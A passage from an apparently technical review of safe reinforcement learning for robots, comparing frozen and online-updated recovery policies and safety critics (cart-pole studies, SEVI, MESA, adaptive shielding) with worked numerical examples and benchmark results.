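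The task policy learned from everything that happened, including the recovery policy's actions, which at first made up most of its data. Learning from another policy's actions can make a network overestimate the value of actions it has rarely seen. To counter this, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained 50 reward critics for the cart-pole and ten for the drone, instead of the usual two, and used the lowest estimate. The critics tend to disagree about unfamiliar actions, so the lowest estimate for these is usually low. This may be why the system didn't need the relabelling that Recovery RL needed.

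### The same training, very different policies

On the cart-pole, the number of failures depended strongly on which of the four recovery policies was used. There were no failures in any of the three runs with one policy, but more than 25 with the worst. All four were trained with the same procedure for the same number of steps, and differed only in the random seed.

An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so a run of 500,000 steps has at least 1,000 episodes. The best policy had no failures in three runs, so if its failure rate was constant, that rate was below 0.1% with 95% confidence. For the policy with 27 failures in one run, the rate in that run could be as high as 2.7%. A team that pre-trained only one policy could have ended up with either one.

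The experiment is useful for the question of freezing because exploration took place in the same simulator as pre-training, with the same physics and definition of failure. The frozen policies therefore didn't fail because their environment had changed. Some had gaps from the start, which they couldn't correct once frozen.

It also shows that the answer can differ between two copies of the same system. The best policy left no failures for online updates to prevent, so updates could only have made its safety record worse, while the worst policy had plenty of room for improvement.

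A team can find out which kind of policy it has by testing before deployment. If a policy fails in 2.7% of episodes, 110 test episodes have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure, and they take very little effort to run in a simulator. But the test has to include a task policy that explores, because testing the recovery policy alone would mostly show how it behaves in states its own actions lead to. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues plan to improve how they evaluate their recovery policies, and write that a team needs to clearly understand a policy's limitations as well as trust it.

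### Why the recoveries failed

The researchers reviewed the stored episodes that ended in failure to find the cause. On the cart-pole, with thresholds of 70 and 30, the recovery policy was in control every time, much as in Recovery RL's Object Extraction task.

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues conclude that the gate switched too late. They also show a typical failed episode in which the critics' estimates diverged sharply before the failure. The critics learn from the same data but start from different random weights, so their estimates tend to be close where they have had a lot of training and to diverge elsewhere. The researchers take the divergence as a sign that the recovery policy had little training in the states just before the failure.

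Thin pre-training can also cause late switching, because the estimate that triggers the gate comes from the same pre-training as the recovery policy. In a state that pre-training rarely visited, the critics might estimate 60 steps to safety when the recovery policy would never get there. The gate wouldn't switch until the estimate passed 70, and by then it might be too late for any policy to recover.

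The runs with both thresholds at 30 had no failures even though some of the recovery policies were poor, which suggests that switching earlier is enough. But a low threshold also keeps the cart close to balance, where the recovery policy had most of its practice, so these runs don't separate the two explanations. As in Object Extraction, trying other actions from the moment of each takeover would distinguish them.

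Pre-training left these gaps even though the cart-pole's state has only four numbers (position, speed, angle and rate of rotation) and the simulator could start an episode from any state. Gaps are likely to be larger on a physical robot, because a team can't start an episode with the pole already half fallen and the cart at full speed.

### Repairing the gaps without online updates

A team could leave the recovery policy frozen and make the gate react to disagreement between the critics, as Shithil and Liu's SEVI does. The gate would then intervene earlier in unfamiliar states without becoming stricter everywhere. The team could also use disagreement during pre-training, by rewarding the recovery policy for visiting states where its critics disagree. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest both. SQRL's pre-training already did something similar by deliberately sampling actions just below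 the risk threshold, where the critic most needed training to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

Another approach, the SOOPER algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), works with a fallback policy that is conservative but far from optimal, such as one trained on scarce offline data or in an inaccurate simulator. SOOPER uses a probabilistic model of how the system moves, optimistically when it explores and pessimistically when it decides whether to fall back. The paper proves that the system stays safe throughout learning and that the task policy converges to an optimal one.

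SOOPER also discourages the agent from relying on the fallback policy. It plans in a simulated environment where a trajectory ends as soon as the fallback takes over, so the agent loses any reward it could have earned afterwards. The cart-pole's task policy had no such penalty. If a risky route to a goal worked only because the recovery policy took over halfway, the task policy could keep using that route, and the recovery could fail each time.

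### The evidence for fine-tuning

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues also propose fine-tuning the recovery policy during exploration, and write that further analysis in their supplementary material confirms this. But the supplement doesn't report a fine-tuning experiment. Its three plots show the gate's risk estimate and the disagreement within each of the two sets of critics during a single failed cart-pole episode.

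The plots support the diagnosis, since disagreement rose and fell with the switches between policies. The researchers attribute this to the task policy's different aim, which takes the cart to states that the recovery policy rarely visited during pre-training. Fine-tuning would give the recovery policy practice in those states. But nobody in this study updated a recovery policy and counted the failures, so the plots can't show whether the practice would help or would make the policy worse in other states. A follow-up is most likely to appear in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, a 2026 doctoral thesis on safe exploration listed on the *Charly Pecqueux Guezenec* page of ISIR, his robotics institute in Paris.

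This system is better suited to online updates than most because its critics can learn from every recovery, while Recovery RL's critic needs failures. If the critics estimated 40 steps to safety and the recovery took 65, their estimate for that state was too low, and they could learn from the error without the pole ever falling. A worst run with 27 failures may contain far more recoveries than that, all from states where the recovery policy was needed.

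The system already collects data that a team could use to fine-tune the recovery policy. During exploration, it stores the recovery policy's reward and the distance to the limits with every transition, but trains only the task policy on these transitions. The buffer is large enough to keep every transition, so old failures wouldn't drop out of it as they can in Recovery RL. But it doesn't contain the pre-training data, so if a team fine-tuned on the buffer alone, the recovery policy could forget how to handle states that the task policy no longer visits.

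Updating the recovery policy would also remove the design's main advantage, because the critics would need retraining as the policy changed, and a threshold of 70 steps might no longer be right.

The researchers could test this with little extra work by repeating the 12 cart-pole runs with fine-tuning switched on and comparing the results separately for each recovery policy. Fewer failures with the worst policy would show that updates can repair poor pre-training. The best policy had no failures, so its runs would test whether updates make a good policy worse.

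## SEVI: a frozen recovery policy with a gate that measures its own uncertainty

A safety critic can give an unfamiliar action a low risk score because it has no relevant data, and a gate that checks only the score will let that action run. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggested watching for disagreement between several critics. In SEVI, by Shithil and Liu, the critic itself outputs both a risk estimate and a measure of how much evidence supports it. The gate calls the recovery policy if the risk is too high or the evidence too weak.

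In the hardware test, a Franka arm has to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot. The arm fails if it enters forbidden regions around the motherboard or presses too hard. There are also two simulated tasks. In Block Plucking, the arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping any. In Transport Nut, it carries a square nut to a peg without dropping or jamming it.

### The danger of practising near failure

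The training data for the recovery policy came from a person steering the arm by remote control from near-failure back to safety, 150 times for each simulated task and 200 times for the USB task. The training algorithm, TD3+BC, favours actions the critic scores as low-risk and keeps the policy close to the person's actions. Shithil and Liu consider this many demonstrations enough because the policy only has to return the arm to safety, not finish the task.

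The recovery policy then stays fixed because Shithil and Liu object to how a robot would have to collect the data, whereas Li and colleagues' reason was that failures are scarce. A recovery policy acts close to failure, so learning by trial and error means trying worse actions when a mistake can break something. Suppose a policy rescues the arm in 95% of interventions, and random variation in its actions lowers this to 90% while it learns. Over 1,000 interventions, it would fail 50 more times.

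This argument holds in some cases where the scarcity argument doesn't. A company with thousands of robots could get plenty of data by pooling their failures, but every robot that experimented near failure would still risk damage. Because the danger comes from experimenting, the argument doesn't rule out updating the policy offline. A team could record what the frozen policy does, add new demonstrations and retrain it, which is what TD3+BC was designed for. The argument also doesn't apply to the safety critic, which can learn from whatever happens without trying anything new.

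### Four outputs instead of one

SEVI's critic uses a method that Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, developed for neural networks that predict a number. It works as follows:

1. The critic computes the usual target y from the recursion, here with γ = 0.99, and limits it to between 0.01 and 0.99.
2. It converts y to log-odds, z = ln(y / (1 − y)). On this scale, 0 means a risk of 50%.
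3. For each state and action, the network outputs four numbers: m, ν, α and β. The best estimate of z is m. The evidence behind it is expressed by ν and α, which Amini and colleagues interpret as counts of "virtual observations". The scale of the noise depends on β.
4. The gate converts m back into a risk and calculates the uncertainty:

β / (ν(α − 1))

The estimated noise is β/(α − 1), so the formula divides the noise by the number of observations behind the estimate. The squared standard error of an average works the same way. Here are two actions with the same risk and the same noise, but different amounts of evidence:

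| Evidence | m | ν | α | β | Risk | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | −0.85 | 10 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.30 | 2.5 / (10 × 5) = 0.05 |
| Weak | −0.85 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.5 / (0.5 × 1) = 1 |

Within one standard deviation of m, the risk ranges from 0.25 to 0.35 for the first action and from 0.14 to 0.54 for the second. For the USB task, the thresholds are 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty, so the gate runs the first action and blocks the second. With only the risk threshold, it would run both.

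Training adjusts the critic's four outputs to make the observed targets likely. It also adds a penalty, |z − m| × (2ν + α), which is large when the critic assigns high evidence to a wrong estimate. Both parts of training use only recorded data, so nothing directly trains the critic to assign low evidence to situations missing from that data.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) shows that, for a given m and α, the first part of training depends on ν and β only through the combination β(1 + ν)/(να). In the weak row, raising ν to 10 and β to 1.36 leaves that combination at 0.75, so the outputs fit the data equally well. But the uncertainty drops from 1 to 0.14, and the gate would run the action. Meinert and colleagues found that in practice the uncertainty mostly reflects how fast the network learned each region, and they conclude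 that the values are meaningful only relative to each other. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion but notes that relative values are enough to flag unfamiliar inputs.

Relative values are enough for SEVI's gate too, because Shithil and Liu set its thresholds on recorded runs. But retraining the critic could change the scale of its values, and a threshold of 0.45 would no longer mean the same thing. A team that updated the critic would have to calibrate it again. Shithil and Liu used 50 failed runs for calibration, and their protected robot would take about ten hours to fail that many times.

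### Is the critic frozen too?

The critic is almost certainly frozen, though Shithil and Liu don't say so outright. Their system diagram places the critic's training in the offline phase, and they describe only the task policy as learning online. The thresholds also stay fixed. The one ambiguity is that the critic trains on "replay data", which could in principle include online experience.

If the critic is frozen, its uncertainty about a given situation never falls. A harmless new way of holding the connector stays unfamiliar for the whole session, so the gate blocks it every time. The robot uses the uncertainty test to avoid unfamiliar situations instead of updating the critic on them.

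In one experiment, Shithil and Liu trained separate critics on 20, 100 and 200 recorded failures from a spot between two VGA ports where the arm sometimes got stuck, then tested them on 50 other failures from there. Critics trained on more failures were less uncertain. This suggests that a critic that kept learning could become more certain about the task policy's new movements. Much of the new data would be safe experience, which is plentiful. The risk is that the critic would also become confident about places where nothing has gone wrong yet.

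Evidential critics can also support continued learning. *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses one in simulated control tasks whose dynamics change at regular intervals, and reports higher returns than comparable algorithms. But that critic estimates reward, not the risk of failure.

### Failures during training

The table shows how many unsafe events each system had while its task policy learned, with the final success rate in brackets. The simulated results are averages of five runs, and the USB results are averages of three sessions.

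| Task | No safety components | SQRL-style critic | SEVI, risk test only | SEVI, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Plucking | 270 (67%) | 220 (75%) | 234 (77%) | 154 (81%) |
| Transport Nut | 450 (52%) | 358 (61%) | 360 (63%) | 310 (67%) |
| USB insertion | 56 (71%) | 35 (68%) | 32 (66%) | 15 (83%) |

SEVI had 30.0%, 13.4% and 57.1% fewer unsafe events than the SQRL-style system. These differences are much larger than the spread between runs, which was at most five events for either system. Shithil and Liu summarise them as a reduction of 13.4 to 57.1% "relative to recovery-based safe RL", but the figures come from a comparison with a single baseline that they built themselves. That baseline combines a critic like SQRL's with SEVI's own frozen recovery policy, so the comparison isolates the effect of the gate. Shithil and Liu didn't run Recovery RL with its online updates.

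Without the uncertainty test, SEVI did no better than this baseline in simulation and only slightly better on the real arm. The four-output critic therefore adds little protection if the gate uses only its risk estimate. Adding the uncertainty test cut unsafe events by 34.2%, 13.9% and 53.1%. Testing uncertainty alone was worse than testing risk alone, which makes sense because the critic's uncertainty can be low even when its risk estimate is high.

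The task policy still learned with the gate in place. Shithil and Liu show learning curves for one USB session, in which interventions became less frequent as the policy improved. After 175 minutes, SEVI succeeded 84% of the time and took 7.6 seconds per cycle, compared with 69% and 11.4 seconds for the baseline. Changing both thresholds by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9% on every task, but Shithil and Liu don't report how this affected the number of failures.

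SEVI uses the evidential method partly for its speed. The usual way to measure uncertainty is to compare several separately trained critics. On the real arm, SEVI's critic took 2.6 milliseconds per decision, and a group of five critics took 8.2. The arm makes a decision every 100 milliseconds, so either would have been fast enough.

### New cables and new objects

Shithil and Liu tested distribution shift separately from learning by checking whether the critic could distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. They moved the cameras and objects in simulation, and on the real arm they rearranged the cables and added objects that were new to the critic.

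| Task | Unsafe runs detected: familiar | Unsafe runs detected: shifted | Safe runs without an alarm: familiar | Safe runs without an alarm: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Plucking | 92% | 73% | 94% | 88% |
| Transport Nut | 66% | 48% | 83% | 83% |
| USB insertion | 82% | 57% | 86% | 91% |

Balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was higher for SEVI than for any other critic in every setting. It was 74% on the shifted USB runs, compared with 64% for the group of five critics and 58% for the SQRL-style critic. But SEVI missed 43% of the unsafe runs with new cables and objects, up from 18% in the familiar setup.

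SEVI's uncertainty can also stay below its alarm threshold when the scene has changed a lot. By a standard measure of distance in the critic's internal features, the shifted USB runs were far from the familiar ones, at more than 8.5 compared with an average of about 1.2. Yet SEVI raised no alarm in 91% of the safe shifted runs. This avoids needless interventions, but it means a team can't take the absence of an alarm as proof that the situation is familiar to the critic.

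In all six settings, the full system also left more safe runs without an alarm than the risk-only version did. In the shifted USB runs, the figures were 91% and 64%. This is odd, because adding a second test to the same gate can't by itself reduce alarms. The full system probably used a higher risk threshold, which it could do because the uncertainty test caught some of the dangers. If so, part of its advantage in these tests comes from the changed threshold.

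Another hardware experiment gives cleaner evidence because Shithil and Liu kept the critic, thresholds and task policy fixed. Adding the uncertainty test reduced unsafe events from 32 to 16 when the recovery policy had to back away from unintended contact, and from 33 to 15 when it had to free a stuck arm.

Results from image classification are less encouraging. *probly* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for machine learning, reports that two evidential models were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images, while groups of separately trained networks did much better. Those models classify images rather than estimate risk, but the result is a reason to test the method again on each new robot.

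### When the situation is new to the recovery policy too

Even a perfect uncertainty test would only determine when the recovery policy takes over. If the gate trips because the critic has little data about a situation, the recovery policy may have little too, since its 200 demonstrations come from the same task. The critic's risk estimate also shaped the recovery policy's training reward, with no penalty for uncertainty. In an unfamiliar state, the policy may therefore follow a risk estimate that was unreliable enough to trip the gate.

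How much freezing the recovery policy matters depends on what changes after deployment. Backing away from the slot should still work if someone leaves a pen next to the motherboard, but it could pull a cable loose if one now crosses the escape path. Shithil and Liu didn't measure how often their recovery policy succeeds under distribution shift.

Two other benchmarks suggest that the loss can be large. *RoboRecover* (2026) tested six robot policies that succeeded at least 85% of the time on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, by starting them from states where an earlier attempt had gone off course. The best policy succeeded 64% of the time from these states. These were task policies, so a policy trained on recoveries might do better. But in *SafeExplorer*, which uses a frozen recovery policy, 8.7% of interventions on a simulated four-legged robot ended in a fall, over 40 times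 the rate on another simulated robot.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) argue in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that detecting unfamiliar situations isn't enough, because detection alone doesn't let a robot act on its uncertainty. Their system has a world model and a group of networks that predict the model's next state. If the networks disagree too much about an imagined step, the system treats that step as a failure, even if nothing breaks. Before deployment, it trains the recovery policy to avoid both these uncertain steps and ordinary failures.

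The gate can then trip while the robot is still in a familiar situation, and the recovery policy has learned to keep it in one. Seo and colleagues report that this prevented failures in simulation and on a Franka arm, including while a person steered the arm through a game of Jenga. SEVI could do the same by subtracting the uncertainty from the recovery policy's reward, and it still wouldn't need to update anything after deployment. But this helps only when the robot's own actions would lead it into an unfamiliar situation. If someone rearranges the cables overnight, the robot starts the day in an unfamiliar situation and may have no familiar one to return to.

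A simpler option is a scripted response. *InFeR* (2025), a system for robots that navigate by camera, has the robot go back through states known to be safe or turn away from the unfamiliar part of the scene. If this fails too many times, the robot stops and requests help from a person. A script can't forget and needs no failure data, but it requires a robot that can retrace its path and stop safely, and the drone in the previous section couldn't rely on stopping.

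### Detectors trained only on successes

If the gate can respond to unfamiliarity, a team might not need any failures to build it. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested this with FAIL-Detect, a warning system for robots that imitate human demonstrations. It learns from successful runs only, in two stages:

1. A model learns to score how unusual each moment is compared with the successful runs.
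2. The system scores some further successful runs and sets an upper limit for each moment of the task, so that a chosen share of new successes, such as 95%, should stay below it throughout. Any run that crosses the limit triggers an alarm.

Calibrating on successes suits rare failures, because successes are plentiful. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) needed only 19 successful runs per task to set a threshold with a 5% false-alarm target. However, this calibration limits only false alarms. Luo and colleagues' method guarantees a limit on missed failures, but it needs at least 19 examples of failure for a 5% target. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that guaranteeing detection would require failed runs as well.

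FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on a two-armed robot. These figures use the best scoring method for each task, so a team that had to choose one method in advance would probably get lower accuracy. Evidential regression was one of the methods tested, but the most consistent was logpZO, a score that estimates how common an observation is in successful runs.

logpZO has done less well in more recent tests. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), its balanced accuracy was 64%, compared with 72% for a newer detector that also needs only successful runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports 62% for logpZO on familiar tasks and 67% on new ones, compared with 50% for random guessing.

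Such detectors also raise many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose one run in 100 fails, and the detector correctly classifies 76% of failures and 76% of successes. It would then raise about 31 false alarms for every failure it catches. If each alarm triggers a recovery, the robot will spend much of its time on recoveries it doesn't need.

Distribution shift makes this worse. On the real robot, Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel it had to fold and, in another task, used a towel in a new colour. Most of the scoring methods became too cautious with limits set in the familiar conditions, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Setting new limits from successes in the new conditions improved the results. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) instead passes each alarm to a vision-language model, which dismisses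 harmless changes.

A task policy that keeps learning would cause the same problem even if its surroundings never changed. The robots in Xu and colleagues' tests imitate demonstrations, so their successes should resemble each other. SEVI's task policy, however, is supposed to improve on the movements it was shown, and a faster way to insert the plug could look as unusual as a slip. A critic trained on failures has at least some information about which unusual movements are dangerous.

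A team could combine the two methods by freezing a critic trained on failures and regularly resetting the limits of a success-based detector from recent runs. Part of the gate could then adjust to changes in the task policy without waiting for failures. But a run would count as a success even if the plug scraped past the VGA port before going in, and after enough of those runs the detector would stop flagging scraping.

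## MESA: preparing a safety critic to adapt to a changed robot

Freezing the safety critic is hardest to defend when the robot changes. Suppose a mobile robot can stop within two time steps, so its critic has learned that driving at full speed three steps from a wall carries little risk. Then the brakes wear, and stopping takes four steps. The same action in the same position now makes a collision certain, and with γ = 0.8 its Q-value should be 0.512. A frozen critic still outputs, say, 0.05, so a gate with a threshold of 0.3 allows the action.

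Each action now leads to different states, so the old risk estimates no longer apply, even though the wall hasn't moved and touching it still counts as a failure. A frozen recovery policy is also out of date, because it learned to stop with good brakes.

Some of the earlier remedies don't help when the robot itself changes. The cart-pole critics that measure the way back to safety depend on how the cart moves, even though they don't depend on the task policy. SEVI's gate reacts to unfamiliar states and actions, but the robot's position and speed don't reveal worn brakes, so the gate doesn't react at first.

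*MESA* (meta-learning for safe adaptation) prepares a safety critic for changes in the robot, such as a falling battery voltage, worn parts or a joint that loses power. It trains the critic on data from many robots that behave differently, so that a small amount of data from the changed robot is enough to correct the critic.

### A starting point for a few gradient steps

A neural network learns by gradient steps, which are small changes to its weights in the direction that reduces its error fastest. Meta-learning uses experience with several related problems to learn a new one faster. MESA uses a version called model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for starting weights that can adapt to a new problem in a few gradient steps.

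Let ψ be the critic's weights and L_i(ψ) its error on data from training environment i. One gradient step of size α in that environment gives the weights

ψ_i = ψ − α ∇L_i(ψ)

MAML then chooses ψ to minimise the average over the training environments of L_i(ψ_i), the error after the adaptation step. Ordinary joint training instead minimises the average of L_i(ψ), the error before any adaptation.

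The two can lead to very different starting points. Suppose the critic has only one adjustable number, the distance from the wall at which it warns. The correct value is 10 cm with good brakes and 30 cm with worn ones. The error is proportional to the square of the gap between the critic's number and the correct value, and the same gap produces three times as much error with good brakes. One gradient step closes 90% of the gap with good brakes and 30% with worn ones.

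| Method | Starting value | After one step, good brakes | After one step, worn brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 15 cm | 10.5 cm | 19.5 cm |
| MAML | 28.8 cm | 11.9 cm | 29.2 cm |

Joint training settles near the steeper environment, and after one gradient step the warning still comes far too late for worn brakes. MAML starts close to the value that is hard to reach, because one step from there gets near the other value.

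### The three phases

MESA applies this in three phases:

1. In the offline phase, it meta-learns the critic from recorded data. Each training environment has different dynamics (the way actions change the state) but the same definition of failure. The recovery policy gets no meta-learning of its own and simply learns to choose actions with a low Q.
2. It adapts the critic to the changed robot with 100 to 500 gradient steps on a smaller recorded dataset from that robot. The recovery policy trains on the same data.
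3. In the online phase, the task policy starts to learn, and the critic and the recovery policy keep updating at every step, as in Recovery RL.

The objective in the first phase covers a single gradient step, but the second phase takes hundreds. Only experiments can show whether the advantage of a good starting point lasts that long.

The third phase also has to make the critic less cautious. *MESA* describes the initial critic as pessimistic because its data consist largely of failures, but failures make up only 3.5 to 28% of the recorded training steps. More likely, the critic is pessimistic because the random or half-trained policies that collected the data behaved recklessly. Whatever its cause, safe experience can correct excessive caution, so the rarity of failures is not a reason to freeze the critic in this phase.

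### Tests on changed robots

The tests used five simulated environments. In two navigation tasks, the agent's response to its commands changes. In the third, a cart balances a pole 1 unit long after training with poles 0.4 to 0.8 units long. The other two use a two-legged runner, HalfCheetah, and a four-legged robot, Ant, each with a joint that has lost power. HalfCheetah fails when its head touches the ground, and Ant fails when its torso does. The agent can't directly observe any of these changes.

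| Environment | Failures in all training data | Steps in the adaptation data | Failures in the adaptation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 13,600 to 17,000 | about 100 | 15 |
| Navigation 2 | 24,000 to 30,000 | about 200 | 36 |
| Cart-pole | about 90,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah | about 56,000 | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| Ant | about 339,000 | 40,000 | 11,200 |

The adaptation datasets are small only in comparison with the training data. HalfCheetah's contains 2,400 failures, more than six times as many as Recovery RL's whole offline dataset for Object Extraction. These failures come from 40 episodes and may represent far fewer accidents, because recording continued after each failure and a robot lying on its head could add another failure at every step.

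The main baselines used the data differently. Recovery RL trained its critic only on the adaptation data. A multi-task version trained one critic on all the environments together, then adapted it with the same number of gradient steps as MESA. CARL, an earlier method, learns a model of how robots move in several environments and plans cautiously where that model is uncertain.

*MESA* plots its results as curves averaged over five runs and reports up to 50% fewer failures with similar task performance. The benefit was clearest on HalfCheetah and Ant. On the cart-pole, MESA did about as well as the other methods. In the navigation tasks, the multi-task version came close to MESA, probably because the safe routes stay much the same when the agent's response changes. CARL did best on Navigation 1 but made little progress on Navigation 2. It also had few failures on HalfCheetah and Ant, mainly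 because it hardly moved.

Both MESA and the Recovery RL baseline kept updating in the online phase, so the comparison doesn't show how much those updates contributed. Testing a version of MESA with the critic and recovery policy frozen after the second phase would show this. It might do nearly as well, since the adaptation data already describe the changed robot. Much worse performance would show that one round of adaptation is not enough.

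### Less data and another kind of damage

MESA still worked well on HalfCheetah with a quarter of the adaptation data (10,000 steps, or ten episodes). With an eighth or a sixteenth, performance fell noticeably because the critic had too little data to learn what was dangerous for the changed robot.

Ten episodes are easy to collect in a simulator. On a real robot, collecting them would mean letting a damaged machine move at random and keep going after each fall, before the adapted critic can protect it. A team might accept that for a small walking robot in a padded room, but not for a drone or a robot carrying fragile goods.

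In another test, joints kept 50 to 95% of their power, although the training data covered only complete losses. MESA had far fewer failures than the multi-task version and did the task better. *MESA* treats this as a larger departure from the training environments, but the new kind of damage is milder, since a joint with 80% of its power behaves more like a healthy joint than one with no power does. The test doesn't show what happens when the damage is worse than anything in training.

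### The failures have to come from somewhere

Meta-learning needs fewer failures from the changed robot because it uses many more from other robots. For HalfCheetah, the training data contain about 56,000 failure steps. These failures also have to be relevant to the new damage. Thousands of collisions by robots with worn brakes would do little to prepare a critic for a robot with a loose camera.

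*MESA* suggests using accident logs from earlier deployments. These would build up slowly for a reliable product, and a company would have to sort the accidents by the robot's condition at the time, which may be unknown. Simulation is more practical because engineers can disable any joint, but they have to anticipate the damage and simulate its effects correctly.

The experiments reduced the adaptation data but not the training data, so they don't show how many failures or kinds of damage the first phase needs. Four training environments were enough to produce a benefit for HalfCheetah, and three were enough for Ant.

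### Adapting while the weights stay fixed

Several newer systems adapt to a change without updating any network weights. They infer the type of environment from recent experience and pass the result to the safety components as an extra input.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, do this for hidden properties such as friction or mass. Their system learns a set of basis functions, neural networks that each predict movement in a different way, and combines them:

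predicted next state = b₁g₁(s,a) + b₂g₂(s,a) + … + b_k g_k(s,a)

The networks g₁ to g_k stay fixed after training. As the robot moves, the system recalculates the weights b₁ to b_k so that the formula fits recent transitions. Suppose g₁ predicts movement on a dry floor and g₂ on a wet one. If the robot starts to slide, b₂ goes up, and the gate's predicted braking distances get longer. The gate also keeps a safety margin based on the model's prediction errors.

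This requires no failures, because a robot can learn that the floor is slippery by braking in the middle of the room. In simulated tests with hidden properties outside the training range, the system balanced reward and safety better than earlier methods.

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, use a network that estimates the current task from recent experience, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. Their safety critic and recovery policy take the estimate as an input, so the predicted risk depends on what the robot has learned so far. Suppose a jump is safe with a probability of 0.99 when a joint works and 0.6 when it is broken. If both conditions are equally likely given the robot's experience, the estimated probability of a safe jump should be 0.795. If further movements raise the probability of a broken joint to 95%,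 the estimate falls to about 0.62.

The ISDAC paper criticizes MAML-style methods for needing heavy computation and fresh data from the current policy, and for representing uncertainty about the task only indirectly. ISDAC had almost no failures in two sets of simulated HalfCheetah tasks and still earned competitive rewards. But these tasks differed only in which direction or how fast the robot was supposed to run. The robot's body and the speed limit that defined failure were the same in every task of a set, so the tests don't show that ISDAC can cope with a broken joint.

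*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison with methods that update their weights. Its system, Q-Barrier, uses frozen critics to predict the remaining cost of an episode, where unsafe events add to the cost. It makes actions less likely if their predicted cost exceeds what is left of a fixed budget. One of the methods it is compared with, SafeMeta, uses a formula to update its policy for each new task. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes an update of this type and claims that it satisfies the safety constraints at every step of adaptation.

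In tests on five simulated tasks, the updating methods either failed to reduce costs consistently or became too cautious to earn much reward. SafeMeta's average cost on HalfCheetah was about 6, against a budget of 1. Adding Q-Barrier's gate to the frozen policy cut the average cost on Ant from 1.34 to 0.34 and raised the reward by 31%. On HalfCheetah, it cut the cost from 1.84 to 0.35 but lowered the reward by 39%.

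This favours frozen weights, but the systems differ in much more than whether they update, and the test tasks changed target speeds and the positions of goals and obstacles, not the robot's body. Q-Barrier also took time to adapt from experience. In two navigation tasks, its costs were at first higher than those of the policy without the gate, and took two or three episodes to fall below them. A budget allows for those higher early costs, but adapting comes too late if the first failure breaks something valuable.

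A fixed network can also misinterpret a change that was missing from its training data. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses this by comparing a learned world model's predictions with what the robot then observes. When the errors grow, the gate scores each action by its worst case over a wider range of possible states. The paper warns against using the critic's training error for this purpose, since a critic trained on a wrong model can be perfectly consistent with that model. FARL could apply the same check to its frozen world model after a robot is damaged, without needing any failures.

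### Updates calculated from known physics

If engineers know the robot's equations of motion, the safety components can change during use without learning from failures at all. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, start with an approximate safety value h for each state, which is positive where the robot should be able to stay safe. They then repeatedly apply an update, one version of which is

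h_new(x) = h(x) + Δ min(0, H(x))

H(x) is how fast h would change in state x under the best control and the worst disturbances, such as wind. If even the best control can't stop h from falling, the update lowers the value of that state, with Δ setting the size of the change. Otherwise, the value stays the same. Repeated updates can therefore make this version stricter but never more permissive.

Tonkens and colleagues ran their method on ground vehicles and quadcopters, which adapted during operation to new obstacles and to wind that the original calculation had left out. They prove that the method reaches a safe value function, provided the equations and the limits on the disturbances are correct. The standard version of this calculation usually works only for systems with fewer than six state variables, because the number of states to check grows exponentially with the number of variables.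 A faster variant updates only the affected region. Neither version would account for a broken joint until the equations were corrected.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) adds a rule for when the gate must stop updating. The gate starts with wide limits on unknown properties of the environment and narrows them as data come in, which lets the agent act more boldly. Each update uses part of a safety budget. If the budget is a 1% chance of error and each update uses 0.1%, the system can make ten updates before its limits must stay fixed. The task policy can keep learning after that.

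This settles when to freeze, as long as the environment then stays the same. If it changes regularly, the system needs a new budget each time, and the risks add up. With a budget of 0.1% per episode, the upper bound on total risk reaches 100% after 1,000 episodes.

### When adaptation would come too late

A system that can adapt may still adapt too slowly. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes to predict this and make the gate stricter before the change arrives. The method works as follows:

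1. A network summarises recent transitions as a list of numbers, the context, which might reflect how dense and aggressive the traffic is.
2. A second network predicts the context ten updates ahead. The distance between the current and the predicted context, A, measures how much the system will have to adapt.
3. The system compares A with its capacity, C. To set C, it looks at earlier changes after which the failure rate fell below a target within 1,000 steps, and takes a value near the top of their range.
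4. If the ratio ρ = A/C is above 1, the gate lowers its threshold from τ₀ to τ₀ − λ(ρ − 1), where λ determines how strongly it reacts.

Suppose the system has usually recovered from changes of up to 2 units, and the predicted change is 3. Then ρ is 1.5. With τ₀ = 0.3 and λ = 0.2, the threshold drops to 0.2, and an action with a risk of 0.25 no longer passes. The gate picks the least risky action that passes, or a cautious fallback if none does. While ρ is above 1, the method can also subtract a penalty from the reward for risky actions, so the task policy learns to avoid them.

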